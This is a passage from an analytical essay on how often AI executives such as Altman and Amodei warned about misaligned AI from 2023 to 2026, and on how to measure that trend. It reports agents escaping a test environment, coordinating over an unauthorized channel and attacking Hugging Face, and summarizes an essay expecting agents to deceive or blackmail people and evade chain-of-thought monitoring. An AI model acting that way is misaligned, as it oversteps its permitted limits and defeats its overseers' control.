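| Appearance in 2025 | Closest question to misaligned AI | What Altman said | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
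| Stratechery, March | Whether teaching AI to lie is an alignment problem | A model was following its instructions | No warning in this answer |
| Federal Reserve, 22 July | What keeps him up at night, after a mention of AI killing everyone | Loss of control would be a very grave concern | Strict tally |
| Theo Von, 23 July | Bengio's concern about deception | There are real risks | Loose tally at most |

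A researcher using only accurate quotations could reach opposite conclusions about Altman, depending on which appearances they compared. He would seem to have said less about misaligned AI over time if they compared a frightening 2023 interview with the *Stratechery* conversation, but to have become more explicit about it if they compared his 2023 Senate testimony with the Federal Reserve talk.

Altman's answer to Thompson about lying also shows why the share of questions that draw a warning matters as much as the number of questions. Thompson used the word "alignment", but Altman told a story about a competitor instead. Interviewers can make a warning more likely, but they can't force a guest to give one.

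### The choice of venue

Executives decide which interview invitations to accept, and a well-known one can choose hosts who are unlikely to ask about extinction. A fall in the number of such questions might therefore result from an executive's decision to avoid the subject.

Suppose an executive makes 40 appearances a year. Hosts at policy events ask him about the danger 90% of the time, and business and entertainment hosts ask 10% of the time. In the first year he accepts 35 policy events and 5 business or entertainment appearances, so hosts ask in about 32 of the 40, or 80%. In the later year he accepts 10 policy events and 30 business or entertainment appearances, so hosts ask in 12 of the 40, or 30%. This is the same fall in questions as before, but it happened because the executive accepted different invitations, not because any host became less interested in the danger.

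An executive can also raise the subject without being asked, and one who believes that his own technology could escape human control has good reason to do so, even when the host is more interested in advertising. In the earlier example, the fall in questions had a large effect on the executive's total rate because he warned in only 10% of the appearances where nobody asked. If he had warned in 60% of them, the same fall would have reduced his total rate only from 68% to 63%.

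Altman's appearances in 2025 lend some support to this objection. Von came to OpenAI's headquarters to record the podcast, so nobody forced the interview on Altman. At the Federal Reserve, he answered questions for about 20 of the transcript's 25 pages before he mentioned loss of control. He came close to the subject near the beginning, when he said AI would at some point invent its own next versions, but he presented this as a reason to expect faster progress.

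Executives don't fully control where they speak or what they talk about. Congress chooses the subject of a hearing. By 2025 banks were important customers of OpenAI, and a conference of bankers would have invited Altman to talk about banking even if he had wanted to discuss extinction. An executive whose product becomes popular will receive more invitations from people who want to know how it affects their work. The mix of venues could therefore change a lot even if executives weren't trying to avoid difficult questions.

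Altman also waited for questions in 2023. He made his "lights out" remark that January in answer to an audience member, and at the Senate in May he described his worst fear only after Marcus pointed out that he hadn't. If he rarely raised the danger himself in spoken appearances that year, his failure to do so in 2025 is not evidence of a retreat. The objection succeeds only if his unprompted warnings became rarer or he turned away from hosts who would have asked.

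Altman's answer to Blackwell is slight evidence against a deliberate retreat. The question mentioned science fiction, so he could easily have made a joke and moved on, but he explained three ways in which AI could go badly wrong. He still seemed willing to warn when someone raised the danger, at least in front of that audience.

### Evidence that would distinguish the explanations

Records of invitations would be the most useful evidence. If an executive received as many requests from policy events and skeptical interviewers in 2025 as in 2023 but accepted fewer, the executive chose the change in venues. If fewer such requests came in, the change was mainly due to hosts and organizers. Companies rarely publish the requests they decline, although hosts sometimes mention that a guest turned them down. Emails between press offices and producers could also show whether an executive agreed to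 appear only if certain subjects were off limits.

Even without these private records, a researcher could learn a lot from hosts who interview several AI executives. If a host asks most of them about losing control of AI but never asks one guest, that guest may have set conditions, or the host may be deferring to him. If the host stopped asking all of them at about the same time, a general loss of interest would be a more likely explanation.

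Repeated interviews with one host are also useful because they keep the format roughly constant. Thompson first interviewed Altman in February 2023, although Microsoft's Kevin Scott joined them and the subject was a new version of the Bing search engine. Tyler Cowen, whose 2019 conversation with Altman was mostly hopeful about AI, interviewed him again on 17 October 2025. The episode notes for Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025) list "why accidental AI persuasion worries him more than intentional takeover" as a topic. Accidental persuasion resembles the third category Altman described at the Federal Reserve. Altman seems to have discussed AI takeover more directly with Cowen in 2025 than before ChatGPT, even though it worried him less than accidental persuasion.

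To test for news selection, a researcher would take a complete list of an executive's appearances, mark those with a warning, and check which ones the major news outlets reported. This gives the chance of coverage with and without a warning in each year, which is enough to apply the odds formula. The researcher should also note whether each report included the warning. For example, an outlet that reported only the Federal Reserve talk's discussion of voice fraud would count as having covered the appearance but left out the warning.

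## Whether the decline lasted into 2026

By the autumn of 2026, Altman and Amodei were both warning in writing, unprompted, that people could lose control of AI. Any decline in 2024 and 2025 was therefore temporary, at least for these two. Amodei issued a long warning at the start of 2026, while OpenAI's leaders stayed fairly calm until the summer, when AI agents attacked outside companies.

### January to June

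On 26 January, Amodei published a sequel to his hopeful "Machines of Loving Grace", this time about the dangers of AI. It is 20,000 words long, according to Kahn's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (2026). A summary on the forum SoylentNews lists five risks in order: AI models that develop misaligned behavior, people who use AI to make weapons, autocrats who use it to rule, lost jobs and concentrated wealth, and indirect effects on human purpose and biology. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* describes the first risk more starkly, as AI seizing power.

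In his 2023 testimony, Amodei had spent most of his time on biological weapons and treated misaligned AI as a longer-term problem. In the later essay, he put misaligned AI first. But he had announced that this essay would be about risks, so its gloom is no better a measure of his usual message than the earlier essay's cheerfulness.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that public worry peaked in 2023–2024, and complains that some of the least sensible voices rose to the top and made a backlash inevitable. He was describing the whole public debate, not executives, and the period he names includes a year when other observers thought executives were already saying less about misaligned AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected to how Amodei treated people more worried than he is, but found the essay "entirely consistent with his previous statements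 and work".

A few weeks later, Amodei gave a long interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had last interviewed him three years earlier. Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* divides the interview into seven chapters on subjects such as profits, computing power, regulation and China, but none on misalignment. Amodei may still have mentioned it, perhaps under regulation, and a coder would have to read the transcript to find out. The two Patel interviews would make a better matched pair than any two of Amodei's essays.

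OpenAI's public documents that spring gave misalignment less prominence. OpenAI's *Our principles* says there may be periods when the company must work with governments and rivals to solve serious problems before going further, but it lists alignment alongside "safety, or societal problems". TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* found the language much softer than in Altman's 2025 essay, meaning that very powerful AI no longer sounded imminent. The danger it quotes Altman on is that a few companies could end up with all the power. OpenAI also published a policy paper that listed AI systems evading human control among the extreme scenarios to monitor, according to an article reposted on europe.pub.

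In April, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked the industry to choose its words more carefully, saying that some of the conversation about AI "is not necessarily responsible", as Angelo (2026) reported in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*. A week earlier, a man had allegedly thrown a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home, and the authorities found a manifesto in which the man warned that AI would cause human extinction. Lehane criticized "doomers", but also people who promise that everyone will soon live in a beach house. The executives' warnings that Angelo mentions are all about jobs, so Lehane may have been thinking more of those than of rogue AI. His remark still affects how to interpret a decline in warnings, because an executive who fears that they could provoke violence has a reason to say less even if he is as worried as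 ever.

Both companies spoke more openly about danger in June. Anthropic warned of "loss of control" and proposed a global arrangement for pausing development, provided no competitor took advantage of the pause. OpenAI predicted that AI would be building its own successors by March 2028 and suggested an international body that could slow development if necessary. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, a report from the news agency AFP, notes that both had just filed preliminary papers to sell shares to the public.

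OpenAI's June plan, *Built for broad benefit*, by Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is mostly about benefits, and its warning is mild. It says that powerful systems must remain aligned and "subject to human control". The blogger Reece (2026) singled out one passage as slightly new. In it, Altman and Pachocki write that automating everything "would be unfulfilling, and it would be dangerous". They add that AI should not become "untethered" from people's goals, which hints at misalignment, but the quoted passage doesn't say what would happen.

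Amodei published another essay that month, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which he ranks the dangers by how soon he expects them. Cyberattacks come first, because an Anthropic model called Claude Mythos Preview had shown that AI could find serious flaws in other people's software. He thinks biological risks may soon follow and that risks from AI's own autonomy "may not be far behind". This ranking is close to the order of his 2023 testimony. He proposes compulsory outside tests in four areas, including loss of control, and discusses jobs in a separate section. Within five months, Amodei had put misaligned AI first in one essay and third in the next, so a coder who read only one of them could report a rise or a fall, depending on which one.

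虎嗅网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代* (2026), a Chinese summary of an interview, reports that Amodei put the chance of civilizational collapse at 10 to 25%, the same range he gave in October 2023. Comparing only these two estimates would miss that he refused to give one in November 2024 and chose the top of the range in 2025.

### The summer's incidents

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorized channel and about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed similar but less severe incidents involving its models.

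Axios' *Behind the Curtain* calls the attack "what misalignment looks like" and quotes one agent's reasoning. The agent noted that the attack went beyond what the agent was supposed to do, but continued because the task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it. Executives who warned about misaligned AI could now cite an actual case instead of only making forecasts, as they had in 2023, and they had to explain the case if it involved their own company.

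Altman did not sound especially alarmed in his first long interview on the subject after the attack. On 23 August, he told the podcaster David Senra that he worried AI might one day escape human control, but he seemed at least as worried about how people would react. He said some people were so nervous about the risk that they wanted to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety", which could leave a few companies in charge of everything. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) interpreted this as a dig at Amodei. On 1 September, as OpenAI prepared to release a new model, Altman wrote that "no one fully understands the consequences of this".

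### September

On 6 September, Pachocki, who now holds Sutskever's old job, published *An Alien Mind*, the most detailed warning from anyone at the top of OpenAI since Sutskever's in July 2023. He calls alignment "the core problem in AI research" and explains why it is getting harder. Training can teach a system to behave well in familiar situations, but as systems become smarter they face situations unlike any in their training, and developers can't be sure how they will act. A system that learns to achieve very hard goals can also learn to bend its good-sounding principles to justify whatever achieves those goals.

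Developers have relied on reading a model's chain of thought, the steps it writes out as it reasons toward an answer. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can do more without writing anything down. He expects some agents to pursue their own objectives and to bargain with, trick or blackmail people. He concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

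Pachocki expects the boundary between misuse and misalignment to blur, because an agent told to do harm may go much further than its user intended. Such an attack starts as misuse and becomes misalignment, which makes the coder's job harder because they would have to record both.

Six days later, Amodei called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He lists losing control of AI first among the risks, ahead of misuse and economic disruption. He had changed his mind because AI had been playing a growing role in building better AI since about the summer, and because of the Hugging Face attack. He thought that a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Under his plan, companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them with access much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety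 standards and limits, and finally governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states.

Amodei also thinks slowing down "made little sense" in 2023. He writes that studying the alignment of that year's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This suggests that his 2023 and 2026 warnings differ in more than frequency, since the earlier ones were about systems nobody had built yet.

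Replies to the essay came quickly, and The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collected them. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis thought the essay pointed toward the right path, though the details needed work. These replies are endorsements and should be counted separately, like the signatures of 2023.

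According to La Nación's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI*, Altman went further in a post of his own on 14 September, writing that AI could go very badly in two ways. The first was that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and preventing it meant keeping alignment and safety techniques ahead of what models can do. The second was that one person, company or country could have too much power. Insider.gr's *Νέο «καμπανάκι» Άλτμαν για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that he had recently described the risk of human extinction as quite serious. In November 2023 he had said he didn't think everyone would go extinct. Both statements could be sincere, since a risk can be serious without being likely, but their emphasis is very different.

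On 23 September, Altman addressed the United Nations Security Council. He asked for international standards and for people to keep control of critical decisions, particularly military and nuclear ones, according to an AI-assisted summary on CEOInterviews.AI's page *Sam Altman*. He probably emphasized weapons because of his audience, and without a transcript the speech counts toward the loose tally at most.

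### October to the end of November

The warnings continued after the September news. CEOInterviews.AI lists interviews with *Vanity Fair*, *Politico* and CNBC in which Altman discussed loss of control or the safety of new models. It also lists a product launch and a podcast about how he uses his company's new assistant. Anyone calculating his rate for the year would have to include those too.

He named both dangers again on Raj Shamani's podcast. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* quotes him as saying that people might "intentionally or accidentally" cede control to far more capable systems. This warning is broader than misalignment because it also covers the willing dependence on AI that he described at the Federal Reserve in 2025.

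By late November, the idea of letting powerful AI take charge was known as "Handoverism". Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* describes a dispute in which critics accused Anthropic of planning for it and Amodei replied at length online. At the *New York Times* DealBook Summit, Altman said that he and Brockman both considered a gradual handover a terrible idea, according to Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман предупреди за опасността AI да поеме контрола над бъдещето*. A coder should keep these remarks separate from warnings about misaligned AI, although both concern control.

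Altman's remarks are another example of why coders need recordings. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* quotes him as saying that he doesn't want to be a Labrador, and then "I want my kids to be Labradors". The article explains that he was worried about people losing their power to decide, so the second sentence is almost certainly missing a "don't".

OpenAI's leaders were by then proposing limits as well. On 22 November, Pachocki suggested that all developers measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers would agree on a level that none would pass until they could monitor AI better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that unpredicted abilities have appeared as this score improved. Altman called the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile", according to *OpenAI scientist proposes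 industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman asked for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. They wrote in OpenAI's post that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. The proposal resembles the one they made with Sutskever in May 2023, which included an annual limit on the growth of AI's capabilities. In a separate post, which NDTV Profit reproduces, Altman admitted that the new proposal was "not a natural position" for him to be excited about.

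The main statements of the year sort as follows.

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Harm | Did somebody ask? | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Amodei (essay) | Misaligned AI, misuse, jobs | No | Strict |
| April | Lehane | None; criticizes extreme predictions | Unclear | Neither |
| June | Altman and Pachocki (plan) | Mostly unstated | No | Loose at most |
| June | Amodei (essay) | Misuse, then AI autonomy; jobs | No | Strict |
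| June | Amodei (interview) | Collapse, cause unstated | Unclear | Loose |
| 23 August | Altman (podcast) | Loss of control, concentrated power | Unclear | Strict |
| 6 September | Pachocki (essay) | Misaligned AI, misuse | No | Strict |
| 12 September | Amodei (essay) | Loss of control, misuse, jobs | No | Strict |
| September | Musk, Hassabis | None stated | They replied to Amodei | Endorsement only |
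| 14 September | Altman (posts) | Loss of control, concentrated power | No | Strict |
| 23 September | Altman (United Nations) | Control of weapons | Invited to speak | Loose at most |
| 30 November | Altman and Brockman (post) | Loss of control, even of aligned AI | No | Strict |

Altman gave his best-known spoken warnings of 2023 and 2025 in response to questions. In the autumn of 2026, he raised the danger unprompted at least twice. But the list collects notable statements, so it doesn't measure how often either man talked about the danger.

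### How the end year changes the answer

The end year affects the conclusion as much as the starting year. In the invented series used earlier, an executive warned in 10% of his appearances in 2022, 40% in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 15% in 2025. If he then warned in 45% of them in 2026, a comparison with 2023 would show a decline if it ended in 2025 but a rise if it ended in 2026.

| Last year counted | Rate in that year | Difference from 2023 | Straight-line trend since 2023 |
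|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20% | 20 points lower | Down 20 points a year |
| 2025 | 15% | 25 points lower | Down 12.5 points a year |
| 2026 | 45% | 5 points higher | Up 1 point a year |

This executive's warnings about misaligned AI fell steeply if the data end in 2025. Including 2026 makes the trend almost flat, so the decline looks temporary. He did warn less in 2024 and 2025, but it is no longer true that he warns less than he used to.

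The straight line also describes the longer series poorly. The executive's rate fell by more than half and then tripled, but a rise of one point a year makes it look as if he barely changed. It would be better to report each year separately.

Even a one-year average may hide a change within 2026. Suppose the executive made 40 appearances that year, half of them before July. If he warned about misaligned AI in 4 of the first 20 and 14 of the last 20, his rate was 20% before July and 70% afterwards, or 45% for the year. A study that ended in June would have found him still warning only half as often as in 2023.

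Like 2023, 2026 may turn out to be a year in which AI executives talked unusually often about misaligned AI. A researcher in 2028 who used it as the baseline could then easily find another decline.

### How general the return was

The change is clearest at OpenAI. Altman's plan in June was mild, but in September he gave warnings unprompted. His position on regulation also shifted. In 2025 he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous, but he has since welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements for the most advanced AI. This still falls short of the licensing agency he wanted in 2023.

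Amodei is harder to describe as returning to the subject, because he was already giving stark warnings again in 2025. He became more insistent, though, and went from asking for disclosure and testing to asking for a slower pace. Musk had never stopped giving warnings, and his three words of agreement add little to his record. Hassabis endorsed Amodei's direction and mentioned his own proposal for an industry standards body, but that doesn't show whether he talked about misaligned AI more often than in 2025, when he called deception by AI incredibly dangerous.

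Outside this group, the response was mixed. Nadella supported independent auditors in his reply to Amodei, but the rest of the reply was about spreading AI's benefits and letting companies keep control of their own knowledge. The week before, Huang had told a conference that AI laboratories stress security because they plan to sell cybersecurity products, asking, "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, compared the proposed cooperation to a cartel.

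Many of the gravest warnings that autumn came from people who don't run companies, so an apparent rise in concern could reflect a change in who was speaking rather than in what executives said. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic because he thought it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Axios reported that Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment became more robust. Anyone who added such statements to the 2026 figures would need to look for statements from similar people in 2023 and 2024.

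Some people gave similar warnings in 2024, but they reached a much smaller audience. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares views of resignation posts. Jan Leike's post, when he left OpenAI in May 2024, had 6.1 million views. Coxon's passed 100 million within days, although Lichtenberg thinks the argument was much the same. He attributes the difference mainly to timing, since Americans had by then turned against data centers, and to the fact that beliefs can spread simply because people keep seeing them. People will probably remember 2026 as a far more alarmed year than 2024, partly because the warnings reached more people.

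### Whether the talk follows events

Amodei's essays are the best evidence that it does. In June he ranked AI autonomy behind cyberattacks and biology. In September, after the Hugging Face attack, he ranked loss of control first and gave the attack as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. Altman gave a similar explanation in an interview quoted by CEOInterviews.AI. He said it would have been reasonable a year earlier to release something "maybe a little unsafe", but that the models had since become seriously capable.

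Events can't explain all the warnings. Amodei published his January essay six months before the attack, and Musk warned even in years with few events. The June warnings followed a different kind of event, the discovery of what Mythos Preview could do.

Critics preferred a commercial explanation. Gary Marcus told AFP that the June talk of a slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing", meaning publicity ahead of a share sale. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was preparing such a sale and was ahead in the race it now wanted to slow. The timing fits Anthropic better than OpenAI, because on the day of Amodei's essay Altman called a 2026 share offering "ill-advised" over safety concerns, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. The motive doesn't affect a count of warnings, which includes insincere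 ones. But if the motive was a share sale, the warnings should fade after the sale.

The attack may have led to more warnings by frightening the executives, by prompting interviewers to ask, or by making a warning easier to give because the public was already worried. Interviewers' questions can't explain the September essays and posts, which weren't written in response to any. The other two explanations are harder to tell apart. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, calls the timing of Amodei's essay "impeccable", because Coxon's resignation had just made such fears mainstream and the hacks had made them seem real. An executive would have published that week whether frightened by the attack or waiting for a receptive audience.

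If executives talk about misaligned AI in response to events, they should talk about it less once the events stop. In 2023, public interest in existential risk faded within about six months of the extinction statement. Altman and Brockman's post of 30 November came more than four months after the Hugging Face attack, which is some evidence that the talk persisted, but new incidents had kept the subject in the news. Several months without an incident would be a better test.
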